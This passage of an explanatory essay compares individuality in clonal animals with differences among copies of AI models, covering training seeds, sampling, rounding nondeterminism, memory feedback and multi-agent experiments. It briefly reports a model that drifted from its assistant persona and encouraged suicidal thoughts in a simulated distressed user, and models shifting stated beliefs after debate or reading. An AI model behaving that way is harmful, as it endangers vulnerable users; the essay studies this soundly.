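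Plomin now largely accepts that the non-shared part is random, in the sense of unpredictable, but he doesn't think this is that gloomy, because people can treat or prevent a problem without knowing what caused it. If mindfulness training protects children against depression, for example, it could do so whatever unpredictable event would have triggered it. Turkheimer thought the prospect was gloomy only for social scientists, and added that "no one would want to live in a world where it did not [win]."

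Turkheimer and Plomin differ mainly over where the randomness comes from. Turkheimer emphasises complicated histories of events, while Plomin suspects processes inside the body and mind that need no outside event. Twin correlations can't be used to tell which is right, because both accounts predict a large E and no measurable cause.

### Twins and laboratory clones

Animal experiments are better than twin studies at identifying causes. Linneweber and colleagues could silence a fly's neurons and watch its path change, which researchers can't do with children. But Turkheimer points out that animal research has no equivalent of a study of marital status or school performance. Twins let researchers study such traits over decades in the conditions people live in.

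The main weakness of twin studies is that nobody controls or fully records those conditions. Turkheimer imagines "identical environmental twins", people whose experiences match moment by moment. With enough of them, researchers could measure the total effect of the environment as precisely as they now measure the effect of genes. Fish in matched tanks come fairly close to this ideal, but human twins don't, even when they share a bedroom.

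Twins also supply only two copies of each genotype, or occasionally three. If we estimate the variance among people with one genotype from a single pair, the 95 per cent interval runs from a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times it. With thirty flies from one inbred line, the interval is 0.6 to 1.8 times the estimate. Pooling thousands of twin pairs gives a reliable average for people. Researchers have identified which lines of flies are unusually varied, but they can't use pooled twin data to identify which human genotypes are.

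## What can differ between copies of one frozen model

An AI company can run thousands of copies of one model, but most of the chance events that shape the model happen before anyone copies it. Calling the copies clones and their weights a genome wrongly suggests that most of these events happen after copying.

### Are the weights a genome or a brain?

An animal's development starts from its genome, and chance then affects how its brain grows, as it did in the flies with lopsided wiring. Chance plays a similar part in training a model. The software fills the weights with random numbers, then adjusts them as it works through the training data in random order. Both kinds of randomness come from a random number generator, whose starting value programmers call the seed. The trained weights include the results of all these chance events. Copies are made after training, so they all share those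 results. Copying a model is therefore like duplicating an adult fly, including its lopsided wiring.

The weights are therefore more like a finished adult brain than a genome. The table sets out the rest of the comparison.

| In animals | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|
| Genome | The model's design and the training program |
| Matched tanks | The same training data |
| Chance in development | Random starting weights and random order of the data |
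| Adult brain | Trained weights |
| Clonal siblings | Training runs that differ only in their seed |
| One adult, tested many times from the same state | Copies of one trained model with the same context |

Some of these matches are loose. The order of the training data is arguably a kind of experience, so a seed combines experience with chance, which biologists try to separate. An adult brain also keeps changing as the animal learns, while frozen weights do not.

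### Training runs that differ only in their seed

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, tested whether training runs, which may be the real clonal siblings, turn out different. They trained ten networks of the same design to sort small photographs into ten categories, changing only the random starting weights. All ten did about equally well, classifying between 84.4 and 85.9 per cent of test images correctly.

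The networks were much less alike internally. The researchers showed each one 1,000 images and measured how differently it responded to the two images in every pair, which gave about half a million distances per network. These distances agreed closely across networks in the first layer, but in the final layer one network's distances explained only 44 per cent of the variation in another's. The networks mostly agreed on how the ten categories related to each other, but they arranged the images within a category differently. Changing the starting weights had about as much effect as training on a completely different set of photographs from the same categories.

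In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made very small changes to otherwise identical training runs. Changes early in training reliably caused the runs to diverge, but later changes had much less effect. Biologists can't do this experiment on a fish, because they can't grow the same fish twice and disturb it only one of those times.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 language-model training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size generally scored similarly on multiple-choice tests, except for two of the ten largest models, whose training had become unstable.

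Models with similar scores often gave different answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. For questions with four options, each chosen equally often, this means that two models give the same answer about 62 per cent of the time.

Some of this disagreement is probably guesswork, since a small model may give two answers almost the same probability, and a slight difference between runs can then determine which one it picks. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities themselves, using five of the seeds at each size. At first the runs grew more alike, as they all learned which words are common. They then diverged sharply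 when they began to use context, even though each was still getting better at predicting text. Later the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had started. The runs' predictions were most similar for frequent words and function words such as pronouns, and least similar for rare words and for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Today's chatbots are far larger than any of these models, so seeds may matter less for them, at least for ordinary text. Average test scores can be stable across seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports averages of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 for three seeds, though scores on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points.

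But an average can hide differences that appear only when a model has to learn something new. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 very small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models saw each city only as a code and had to infer the geography. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on a new task: giving the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test examples mixed the two regions.

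The models' prediction errors before fine-tuning were all within 5 per cent of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Of the 278 models, 216 scored no higher than about 20 per cent, which a model can reach without connecting the two regions. Most of the failures did not show up on examples from a single region, where the median model was 89 per cent accurate.

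Fine-tuning also involves chance, so Yang and Park fine-tuned each of 43 randomly chosen models ten times, with a different seed each time. Differences between the original training runs accounted for 73.6 per cent of the variance in the results. This proportion is what biologists call repeatability, with each trained model as the individual and each round of fine-tuning as a measurement. At 0.74, it is twice the average for animal behaviour. In a separate set of seven models the figure was 89.9 per cent, but the researchers had chosen those models to span the range from best to worst, which exaggerates the differences.

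Neither the starting weights nor the order of the data made a good model on its own. Yang and Park took ten training runs and paired each run's starting weights with the other runs' data orders. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with a different data order, or how well its data order would do with different starting weights. Turkheimer similarly argues that the effect of an event depends on the person.

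The researchers also trained two poor models to reproduce a good model's internal responses to text. After fine-tuning, their accuracy on the mixed examples reached 27 and 28 per cent. Training them to reproduce the good model's output instead did not help, even though it made their predictions more like the good model's. Two models can therefore behave similarly but differ in what they learn next.

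These were very small models in an artificial world, but some evidence also comes from real language models. Yang and Park fine-tuned the ten largest PolyPythias models on a task that required combining two facts, and accuracy ranged from 30 to 54 per cent. They fine-tuned each model only once for this comparison, so part of the range may be due to chance differences in fine-tuning.

The random seed used in fine-tuning can also affect safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports results from fine-tuning models five times on the same data, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a model with about a billion weights could score from 0.73 to 0.82 on a test of harmfulness.

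So separate training runs do produce something like individuality, which can be strong, but it exists between models. If a company trains a model once and then copies it, every copy shares the result of that one run. If the company then fine-tunes the model separately for two customers, their versions will no longer be identical. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”*, an essay on AI identity, distinguishes models that come from the same pretraining run from models with identical weights. The two customers' models would be the first kind, closer to siblings than to copies.

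### Sampling and rounding

Copies with identical weights can still differ in their sampling, context, persistent memory and the rounding errors of the computers that run them.

Sampling varies from one answer to the next. Users can often control how much through a setting called temperature. A low temperature favours the most probable words, and at 0 the software always takes the most probable one. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that identical requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave varying results at temperature 1, and that OpenAI's interface offered no way to fix the seed. The researchers could set the seed for two open models, and changing it hardly affected results averaged over many answers. One of their main measures, a correlation, averaged 0.974 in one model, with a standard deviation of 0.003 between seeds.

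Copies given the same context often produce different texts even at temperature 0, where the absence of random choice should make the texts identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test that gave Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts.

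The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

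Thinking Machines attributed a frozen model's different answers to the same prompt to the way servers batch requests. A server handles requests from many users together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, although no information passes from one user to another. Many engineers had instead blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order.

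Usually the rounding makes no visible difference. All 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical for the first 102 words or word fragments, until they gave his place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Once two texts differ by a word, the model continues each from a different context, so they may diverge further. When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

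Server load changes constantly, so its effects add to the variation within each copy. Hardware could in principle have a lasting effect on one copy, as a stronger current in one tank could on a single fish. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that outputs at temperature 0 also depend on the type and number of processors, though computing with more digits greatly reduces this dependence. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a fix that takes little compute and makes runs at different levels of precision more alike, but does not guarantee identical outputs. A copy that always ran on one kind of processor might therefore consistently write "Queens" where another wrote "New York City". Such differences should be tiny on average, because rounding changes the probabilities only slightly and alters the choice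 of token only when two candidates are almost tied.

### Context and memory

Context has much larger effects, as in Anthropic's whittling example, but they normally last only as long as the conversation. If we measured two copies repeatedly within their separate conversations, they might look like different individuals, as a fish might if we measured it only during a brief illness. The difference would disappear in new conversations.

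Notes in persistent memory can last much longer. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* argues that if nobody trains the model further, shared memory is the main or only place where a particular AI's knowledge, plans and goals can develop.

To measure lasting differences, it makes sense to count a set of notes and all the copies that use it as one individual. A company might run a thousand conversations at once that all read from and write to the same notes, which gives those copies a common history. It might also run a separate assistant for each customer, and if each assistant has its own notes, it also has its own history.

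### Why identical copies have no individuality

A result in probability called the law of total variance makes the point exact:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | M]) + E[Var(Y | M)]

Y is the behaviour we measure, and M is a copy's context and memory. E[Y | M] is the average behaviour over many reruns of a copy with the same M. The first term on the right is the variance of these averages across copies, which corresponds to the among-individual variance, V_I. The second is the variance among reruns with the same M, averaged across copies, which corresponds to V_W. R is the first term divided by the total variance.

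For a yes-or-no question, the proof of the law is a few lines long. A yes scores 1, a no scores 0, and p is a copy's probability of saying yes.

- The variance between copies is E[p²] − (E[p])².
- The average variance within copies is E[p(1 − p)], or E[p] − E[p²].
- Adding them cancels E[p²] and leaves E[p] − (E[p])², which is the total variance.

If every copy has the same M, every copy also has the same p. The variance between copies is then zero, and so is R. Copies may still give different answers, but none of them has a lasting tendency that the others lack.

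The table applies this to three imaginary populations of copies. In each of them, 80 per cent of all answers are yes.

| Population | V_I | V_W | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy says yes 80% of the time | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Half the copies say yes 90% of the time, half 70% | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Four fifths always say yes, one fifth always say no | 0.16 | 0 | 1 |

The total variance is 0.16 in every case, so we could not tell which population we had from one answer per copy. As with the restless and steady fish, we would have to ask each copy more than once.

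Researchers already apply the same law to the test scores of language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) splits the variance in a model's scores into a part that comes from which questions are in the test and a part that remains when the question is fixed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes a similar split and calls the part due to sampling "prediction variance". In both, the question takes the place of M.

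The standard model makes the same prediction for clonal animals, but nobody can prove that two tanks match, whereas a computer can compare two contexts character by character because they are text. The prediction of zero still holds only if the copies run on equivalent hardware, since otherwise M would have to include the hardware. Each test must also start from the same M, because a copy that takes notes during one test will begin the next in a different state.

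### How notes can turn chance into habit

Identical copies can become different if they keep notes. The example below is a toy model, not a measurement of any real system.

Each copy starts with two notes, one for habit A (such as opening a reply with a summary) and one for habit B (such as opening with a question). Each time it chooses between them, it picks one at random, with probability proportional to the number of notes it has for each habit, then adds a note for the habit it picked.

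A copy is equally likely to pick A or B first. If it picks A, it now has two notes for A and one for B, so it will pick A again with probability 2/3. The chance of picking A twice in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of picking B twice is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. So after two choices, a copy is equally likely to have picked A zero times, once or twice. The same pattern holds for longer runs, so after 100 choices a copy is equally likely to have picked A any number of times from 0 to 100.

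Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn and usually describe it with coloured balls. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* explains that the share of each colour approaches a limit, but the limit is random. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One copy may therefore end up choosing A 90 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, even though both began with the same notes and followed the same rule.

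A quantity spread evenly from 0 to 1 has an average of 1/2 and an average square of 1/3, so its variance, V_I, is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Across all copies, half of the choices are A, so the total variance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. R for later choices is therefore 1/12 ÷ 1/4 = 1/3. Two later choices by the same copy will match two times in three, while choices by different copies will match half the time.

Individuality appears quickly. If we save each copy's notes after n choices and then test it repeatedly, starting each test from those notes, R is n / (3(n + 2)).

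| Choices before the notes are saved | R |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.33 |

R reaches half its eventual value after two choices. According to the textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025), the first handful of draws basically determine the long-run share. Later choices matter less because each is only one note among many. If a copy has 7 notes for A out of 10, one more A raises its share from 70 to about 73 per cent, but if it has 700 out of 1,000, the share rises by only 0.03 percentage points.

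Without notes, each copy would keep choosing A half the time, and R would stay at 0. Sampling normally adds only to the variation within copies, but notes preserve some of its results and turn them into differences between copies. This feedback loop resembles those that may make genetically identical mice behave differently from one another, but here we know that no hidden difference started it.

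The value of 1/3 depends heavily on the details of the model. If a copy starts with s notes in total, R for later choices approaches 1 / (s + 1). Starting with ten notes for each habit would give 1/21, or about 0.05. A strong tendency in the weights, or a detailed persona prompt, might work like a large number of starting notes and keep the copies similar.

Other changes make the copies differ more. If a copy always followed the majority of its notes, its first random choice would settle all the others and R would be 1. Deleting old notes can also increase the differences. If the system keeps only the latest ten, a copy will eventually have ten notes for the same habit by chance, and from then on it can never choose the other. R again tends to 1, although it may take a while. If a copy instead preferred whichever habit it had used less, it would keep returning to an even split, so lasting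 differences would not build up.

Real notes are also more complicated than a tally. A model may ignore a note or treat the behaviour it records as a mistake to avoid, and a user may correct the habit. Experiments are needed to find out how strongly copies with real memories diverge.

### Resetting, rerunning and exchanging memories

The simplest thing experimenters can do with copies but not with animals is reset them. If they delete a copy's context and notes, it returns exactly to the state it started from. Churgin and colleagues needed extra flies to check whether their choice test had affected the recordings, but a copy can take the same test a thousand times with no trace of earlier attempts if it is reset each time.

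Researchers can save a copy at any point and rerun it from there. If they let the sampling vary, the spread of the answers directly measures V_W for that one state. If they change a single sentence in the context and keep everything else the same, they can see how that change affects the answers. Two copies with the same context are Turkheimer's hypothetical "identical environmental twins".

The 1,000 identical texts about Feynman show that someone who controls the server can rerun a model exactly. Outside researchers can send a company's model the same request again, but they may not be able to fix the seed, and they can't choose how busy the server is.

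Finally, experimenters can give one copy another copy's memory, and have begun to do so with agents that keep notes. A memory transplanted between animals would enter a brain that still differed from the donor's in many other ways. Copies of one model have the same weights, so a copy that receives all of another's context and notes differs from it only in sampling and rounding.

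## Experiments with model copies that keep memories

The copies in the toy model of notes and habits drifted apart because each note made the same choice more likely next time. Researchers have since tested whether real models with memories drift apart too. Most of these experiments use agents, which are copies that a program prompts repeatedly, letting each one act and keep its own notes from one prompt to the next.

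### Ten agents with no assigned personality

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) made the first direct attempt in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*. They scattered ten agents over a grid of 50 by 50 squares. All ten ran on the same small version of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2, with no persona prompts and no initial memories. Their starting contexts differed only in name (a number) and position. In each of 100 steps, every agent messaged any others within five squares, updated a summary of its situation that served as its memory, and chose whether to move or stay.

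Which agents met depended on their positions, so they soon had different histories. Those that had met others often chose to stay where they were, while those that had met nobody kept moving. Some agents mentioned caves or hidden treasure that did not exist, and their neighbours began mentioning them too.

The researchers also gave each agent the Myers-Briggs test, whose 93 questions sort people into 16 types using four either-or scales, such as extraversion or introversion. At the start, nine agents tested as one type and the tenth as another. After 100 steps, the agents tested as five different types, and none still had its original type.

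The test makes small differences look large, so five types among ten agents may not show much individuality. On three of the four scales, the agents had started close to the midpoint, where a few changed answers can change the type. If a coin toss decided each agent's result on each of those three scales, ten agents would cover 5.9 of the eight possible types on average, so five is no more than chance would produce.

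The agents' different memories probably did cause them to answer differently at the end, though, because eight of the ten had answered all 93 questions identically at the start. In further runs, ten for each distance that messages could travel, there were fewer types when the agents could not exchange messages. But ENTJ, the "commander" type, was the most common in every condition, which suggests that part of the change came from the model and its instructions and had little to do with interaction between agents.

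Takata and colleagues tested the agents only at the start and the end. An agent that tested as a commander at step 100 might have tested as something else at step 110. If so, the experiment measured a temporary state, like the sluggishness of a fish with a mild infection. Llama 2 is also far weaker than today's models, and a stronger model might keep a steadier character or make more use of its notes.

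Later work supports the idea that the presence of other agents matters. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) reports 208 runs in which agents in groups developed different patterns of behaviour without being assigned roles, while isolated agents showed almost no such differences. Groups that mixed several models differentiated much more than groups that ran on one, so identical weights seem to limit somewhat how far copies diverge.

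*OpenLife* (2026) followed six long-running agents that talked to people and each other on Discord, a chat service. The topics they wrote about diverged over time. The paper attributes this to each agent's concerns and behaviour, "not a stable personality". The researchers also changed the set-up several times during the run. Liu (2026), in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, did find stable differences from identical starting points, but mainly in a prototype without a language model.

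### Fifty agents in ten repeated worlds

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment on a much stronger model, the 122-billion-weight Qwen3.5. Fifty agents shared a closed world with a public feed, private messages and group chats. Each agent wrote its own memory and had a fixed persona prompt describing an invented person. Nobody gave the agents a task. A notification or half an hour without activity activated an agent, which could then read, write to someone, add to its memory or do nothing.

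The researchers ran this world ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total. They did not fix the random seeds, so the worlds differed only through sampling and its effects on the timing of the agents' turns. At eleven checkpoints in each world, they saved every agent and tested a duplicate of it outside the world, so the tests could not affect what happened next.

The fifty agents share their weights but have different persona prompts, so a difference between an agent described as a shy farmer and one described as a talkative nurse was there from the beginning. The counterpart of a clone is therefore the same agent in another world. The ten versions of one agent start with the same weights, persona and empty memory, as ten mollies from one brood start with the same genome, so the experiment resembles fifty clonal lines with ten animals in each. The versions' surroundings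 match only at the start, because each version meets 49 other agents whose histories have also begun to differ between worlds.

Alisch and colleagues do not report how much an agent's own behaviour varied between worlds. The closest figures they give are about friendships. In every world, the agents contacted many others at first, then kept up with only a few. They counted a pair as lasting if the two agents were in contact for at least seven hours in a row, and found about 81 such pairs per world, out of a possible 1,225.

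The table shows how many pairs lasted in more than one world. The last column shows how many we should expect to recur merely because some agents are more sociable than others. To estimate this, the researchers shuffled the partners within each world but kept each agent's number of partners the same.

| Worlds in which the pair lasted | Pairs observed | Pairs expected from sociability |
|---|---|---|
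| 1 or more | 544 | 549 |
| 2 or more | 174 | 189 |
| 3 or more | 56 | 53 |
| 4 or more | 23 | 12 |
| 5 or more | 6 | 2.2 |
| 6 or more | 2 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.05 |

Some pairs recurred more often than chance or sociability can explain, and Alisch and colleagues emphasise the 23 that lasted in four or more worlds. But 370 of the 544 pairs lasted in only one world. We calculate from the table that a pair that lasted in one world had about an 11 per cent chance of lasting in any given other world, compared with 9 per cent expected from sociability and 7 per cent if all pairs were equally likely to last. An agent had about three lasting partners per world, so two versions of it would have a lasting partner in common only about a third of the time.

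If we treat each pair of personas as an individual and each world as a measurement, repeatability (R) is about 0.05. The starting set-up therefore determines very little about who ends up talking to whom, and versions of the same agent mostly form different friendships. Friendship is a demanding measure, however, because it depends on both agents and on who else is around. An agent could behave in much the same way in every world and still make different friends.

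The worlds as a whole were much more alike. Thirty-two of the 37 measures of a world, such as how densely connected its agents were, met the researchers' criterion for stability. The criterion was lenient, since a measure passed if its standard deviation across worlds was below 71 per cent of its average, but the median was 17 per cent. Two worlds may still have equally dense networks with different agents at the centre, much as switching flies to an LED arena left the group average almost the same but changed how individuals ranked.

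Some of what the agents expressed was short-lived. The researchers scored the emotions and traits in each agent's reasoning and used the scores to predict what it would do over the next few hours. After they subtracted each agent's own average, the scores lost half their predictive power within about an hour and a half. That average reflects both the persona and any lasting habits the agent acquired in that world, so we can't tell from this analysis which of the two made an agent's behaviour steady.

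### Swapping memories and personas

In the same experiment, Alisch and colleagues also exchanged memories between agents, which is possible because the agents are copies. In a separate world, they added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then gave its memory to twenty ordinary agents, which kept their own personas, and gave ordinary agents' memories to the authoritarian one. All the agents completed 40 tasks, which yielded 105 measures of behaviour. The table gives each group's average distance from the centre of the ordinary agents, scaled so that the authoritarian agent's most extreme result is 1.

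| Persona | Memory | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

The researchers' summary is that each kind of swap moved an agent about 60 per cent of the way to its donor. Memory had more effect than persona in 15 of the 20 pairs, though the gap was small (0.037). It is remarkable that notes an agent wrote over a few days could have as much effect as the description of who it was supposed to be.

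Part of the reason may be that the notes contained the persona. An authoritarian agent writes authoritarian notes, so the agent that receives them also gets a long sample of that character's voice and opinions. The swap shows that memory can carry an identity from one copy to another, but not that chance events would lead two copies with the same starting persona to form memories that carry different identities. Testing that would require swapping memories between two versions of the same agent, taken from different worlds.

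Researchers restarted a running simulated world after swapping the memories and conversation histories of two ordinary agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn. Jacquelynn then sent 1,148 directed messages in a day, compared with 53 in a restart without the swap. Of the 1,148, 37 per cent went to Leonard's regular partners. One of those partners, Mary, sent Leonard 574 messages in the restart without the swap. After the swap, she sent him none and began writing to Jacquelynn. When the researchers swapped the persona prompts instead and left the memories in place, the agents' activity levels changed, but they mostly kept their own ways of communicating.

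These results come from few cases. The twenty pairs in the main test all use the same authoritarian donor, and another donor's persona might outweigh its memory. The live restarts involved only two pairs of agents. Most of the evidence also comes from one model. In a repeat of the ten worlds with Llama 4 Scout, no pair lasted in four or more worlds, although sociability alone predicted that about two pairs would. Agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash kept up with 39 of their 49 possible partners, which leaves little room for particular friendships.

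Alisch and colleagues acknowledge that agents with a job to do might also behave quite differently from agents that are free to chat. The platform that runs the worlds is proprietary, so other researchers can ask for the data and analysis scripts but can't rerun the experiment.

### Drift over long contexts

Notes work through the context, so it helps to know how far a growing context can shift a frozen model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this inside three open models in *The Assistant Axis*. They had each model play up to 275 characters, such as an editor or a ghost, and compared its internal activity in those roles with its activity when it answered as its usual self. The difference gave them a scale for how close a model is to its default persona, the helpful assistant.

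The researchers then ran conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI playing the user. The models stayed close to the default when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, a model that had drifted from the default encouraged suicidal thoughts.

The drift looks more like a temporary state than a lasting change in the model, because the model's position on the scale seems to depend mainly on the user's latest message. That message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each message also reflects the conversation before it. Asking a routine coding question after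 a long philosophical exchange would be a cleaner test.

*ContextEcho* (2026) suggests that some drift is harder to remove. It tested 23 models on coding sessions far longer than the conversations of Lu and colleagues, and found substantial drift in some of them. Compacting the context (replacing earlier text with a summary) did not reliably restore the model's original behaviour. Such a summary works much like persistent memory, so drift that survives compaction could last into later sessions. But the paper did not test all 23 models on their own transcripts, and a model may respond differently to a history that another model produced.

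A model's stated opinions can shift too. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, had them debate or read, and then asked it again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9 per cent. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its answers to 27.2 per cent of political questions.

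Sampling alone would change some answers, but it probably explains only a small part of the effect, at least for the political questions, since GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent of those answers after researching on the web and summarising what it found. The models tended to move towards the politics of what they had read. Blanking out the sentences most relevant to a question did not consistently reduce the shift, so the general slant of a text seems to matter more than any particular argument in it.

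Two copies with different reading lists could therefore give different political answers. We don't know how long the difference would last, because Geng and colleagues measured the change immediately and left its persistence to future work.

Moltbook is a social network where people's AI agents post and reply to each other. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of these agents for a month and found that their posts matched their declared personas less after a post had done well, and less the more they interacted. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found "interaction without influence": agents ignored feedback and did not adapt to those they talked to. Both findings can be true if agents drift from their personas without becoming more like the agents they talk to.

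*Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) compared what Moltbook agents wrote in successive periods. Differences between agents accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation. This figure overstates repeatability, because with four periods, the minimum for inclusion, chance alone would produce 20 to 25 per cent. The agents also belong to different people, who choose their own models and instructions, so they are closer to a wild population than to a set of clones.

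### How alike copies can be

Other research suggests that copies of a model hardly differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

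In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reproduced the figure of 0.8 but argue that it looks more impressive than it is because the comparison was with answers to different requests, which are bound to be dissimilar. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72. Nobody has measured how similar people's answers would be.

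The repetition is still considerable. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5 per cent of them involved a river. When the researchers told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea's average share of classifiable answers across a dozen topics fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent.

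These copies all started from the same fresh context, so R was zero however much their answers varied. The repetition does show how much chance variation there is for memory to amplify. If 80 per cent of copies begin with a river, most copies will have a river in their first note. In the urn model, the variance between copies cannot exceed 0.16 for a habit that starts at 80 per cent, compared with 0.25 for one that starts at 50 per cent.

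Sameness can make it hard for copies to divide work. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a "symmetry trap", in which agents that think alike and can't communicate all choose the same part of a shared job. If two copies each choose one of two tasks, and each has an 80 per cent chance of choosing the first, they will choose the same task 68 per cent of the time.

On longer tasks, copies tend to follow the same plan with different details. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran each of 19 tasks ten times and scored how similar the runs were. Similarity was 0.87 for the order in which agents used their tools, but 0.69 for details such as search terms and the wording of messages.

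Small differences can still lead to very different results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that runs of the same programming task usually diverged within the first few words. It also describes two runs at temperature 0 that adopted different strategies and had opposite outcomes. In *Business Arena* (2026), where models run a simulated business, 35.2 per cent of the variation in final scores was among repeated runs of the same model. A run's early luck may well have shaped its later decisions, as it does for a mouse that wins its first fight. But each run has only one final score, so we can't tell a run that became a consistently better trader from one that was lucky throughout.

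Instructions can make copies differ reliably. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) gave models many different personas and took three writing samples from each. The persona explained 17 to 51 per cent of the variation in writing style, depending on the model, and the rest was sampling noise. The upper figure exceeds the average repeatability of animal behaviour (0.37), but the prompts specified those differences. Different models also have lasting quirks. *Machine individuality* (2026) attributes 16.9 per cent of the variation in how models rate words to idiosyncrasies of particular models, which all copies of a model share.

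### Lasting differences and mere variability

To measure individuality among copies as biologists do among clones, an experiment needs copies that start out the same and then keep their own memories, and it must measure each copy more than once. The table sorts the main studies by these requirements.

| Study | Same start? | Repeated measurements of each copy with its own memory? | What it measures |
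|---|---|---|---|
| Takata and colleagues | Almost | No, one test after the agents diverged | Differences at one moment |
| Alisch and colleagues | Yes, across worlds | Yes | Recurring friendships and stable worlds |
| Lu and colleagues | Yes | Only within a conversation | A passing state |
| Geng and colleagues | Yes | No, one test after the change | An immediate shift |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | No memory | Variability from sampling |
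| *The Chameleon's Limit* | No, personas differ | No memory | Lasting effects of a prompt |

None of them reports a repeatability for copies that began alike. Alisch and colleagues could probably calculate one from data they already have. For each of the fifty agents, they would compare how much its average test results differ between the ten worlds with how much its results vary between checkpoints within a world. They should leave out the early checkpoints, because the agents had hardly any memories by then. If the ten Leonards differ more than the variation within worlds can explain, they have become individuals in the same sense as clonal fish.

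## What testing one copy says about the others

A company tests some copies of a model before release, and the public then uses others. The results carry over to those others if the following argument is sound:

1. All copies of a model have the same weights.
2. The weights determine how a copy responds to any input.
3. Therefore, whatever a tester learns from one copy is true of every copy.

Both premises are true of a frozen model. A copy with different weights would be a copy of a different model. Strictly, the weights determine only how probable each response is, but sampling and rounding don't give copies noticeably different characters.

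Two copies of a model given the same input are equally likely to give any particular response, so testing one copy shows how the others would behave, but only on the inputs in the test. A copy's input is its whole context, including any notes from persistent memory. Suppose a tester asks a fresh copy 1,000 medical questions and gets no dangerous advice. Any other fresh copy would do about as well on those questions. The test doesn't show how any copy, including the one tested, would answer them after three months of notes from a user who distrusts doctors.

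A tester can safely generalise from one copy to another, but not from some inputs to very different ones. Like a fly's genotype, the weights limit what a copy might do but don't alone determine what it does.

### The case for confidence

One animal is a poor sample of its population, however often we test it. Suppose the total variance in a behaviour is 100 and repeatability (R) is 0.37, so the among-individual variance V_I is 37 and the within-individual variance V_W is 63. If we test one animal n times and use its average to estimate the population's average, the expected squared error is:

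V_I + V_W / n

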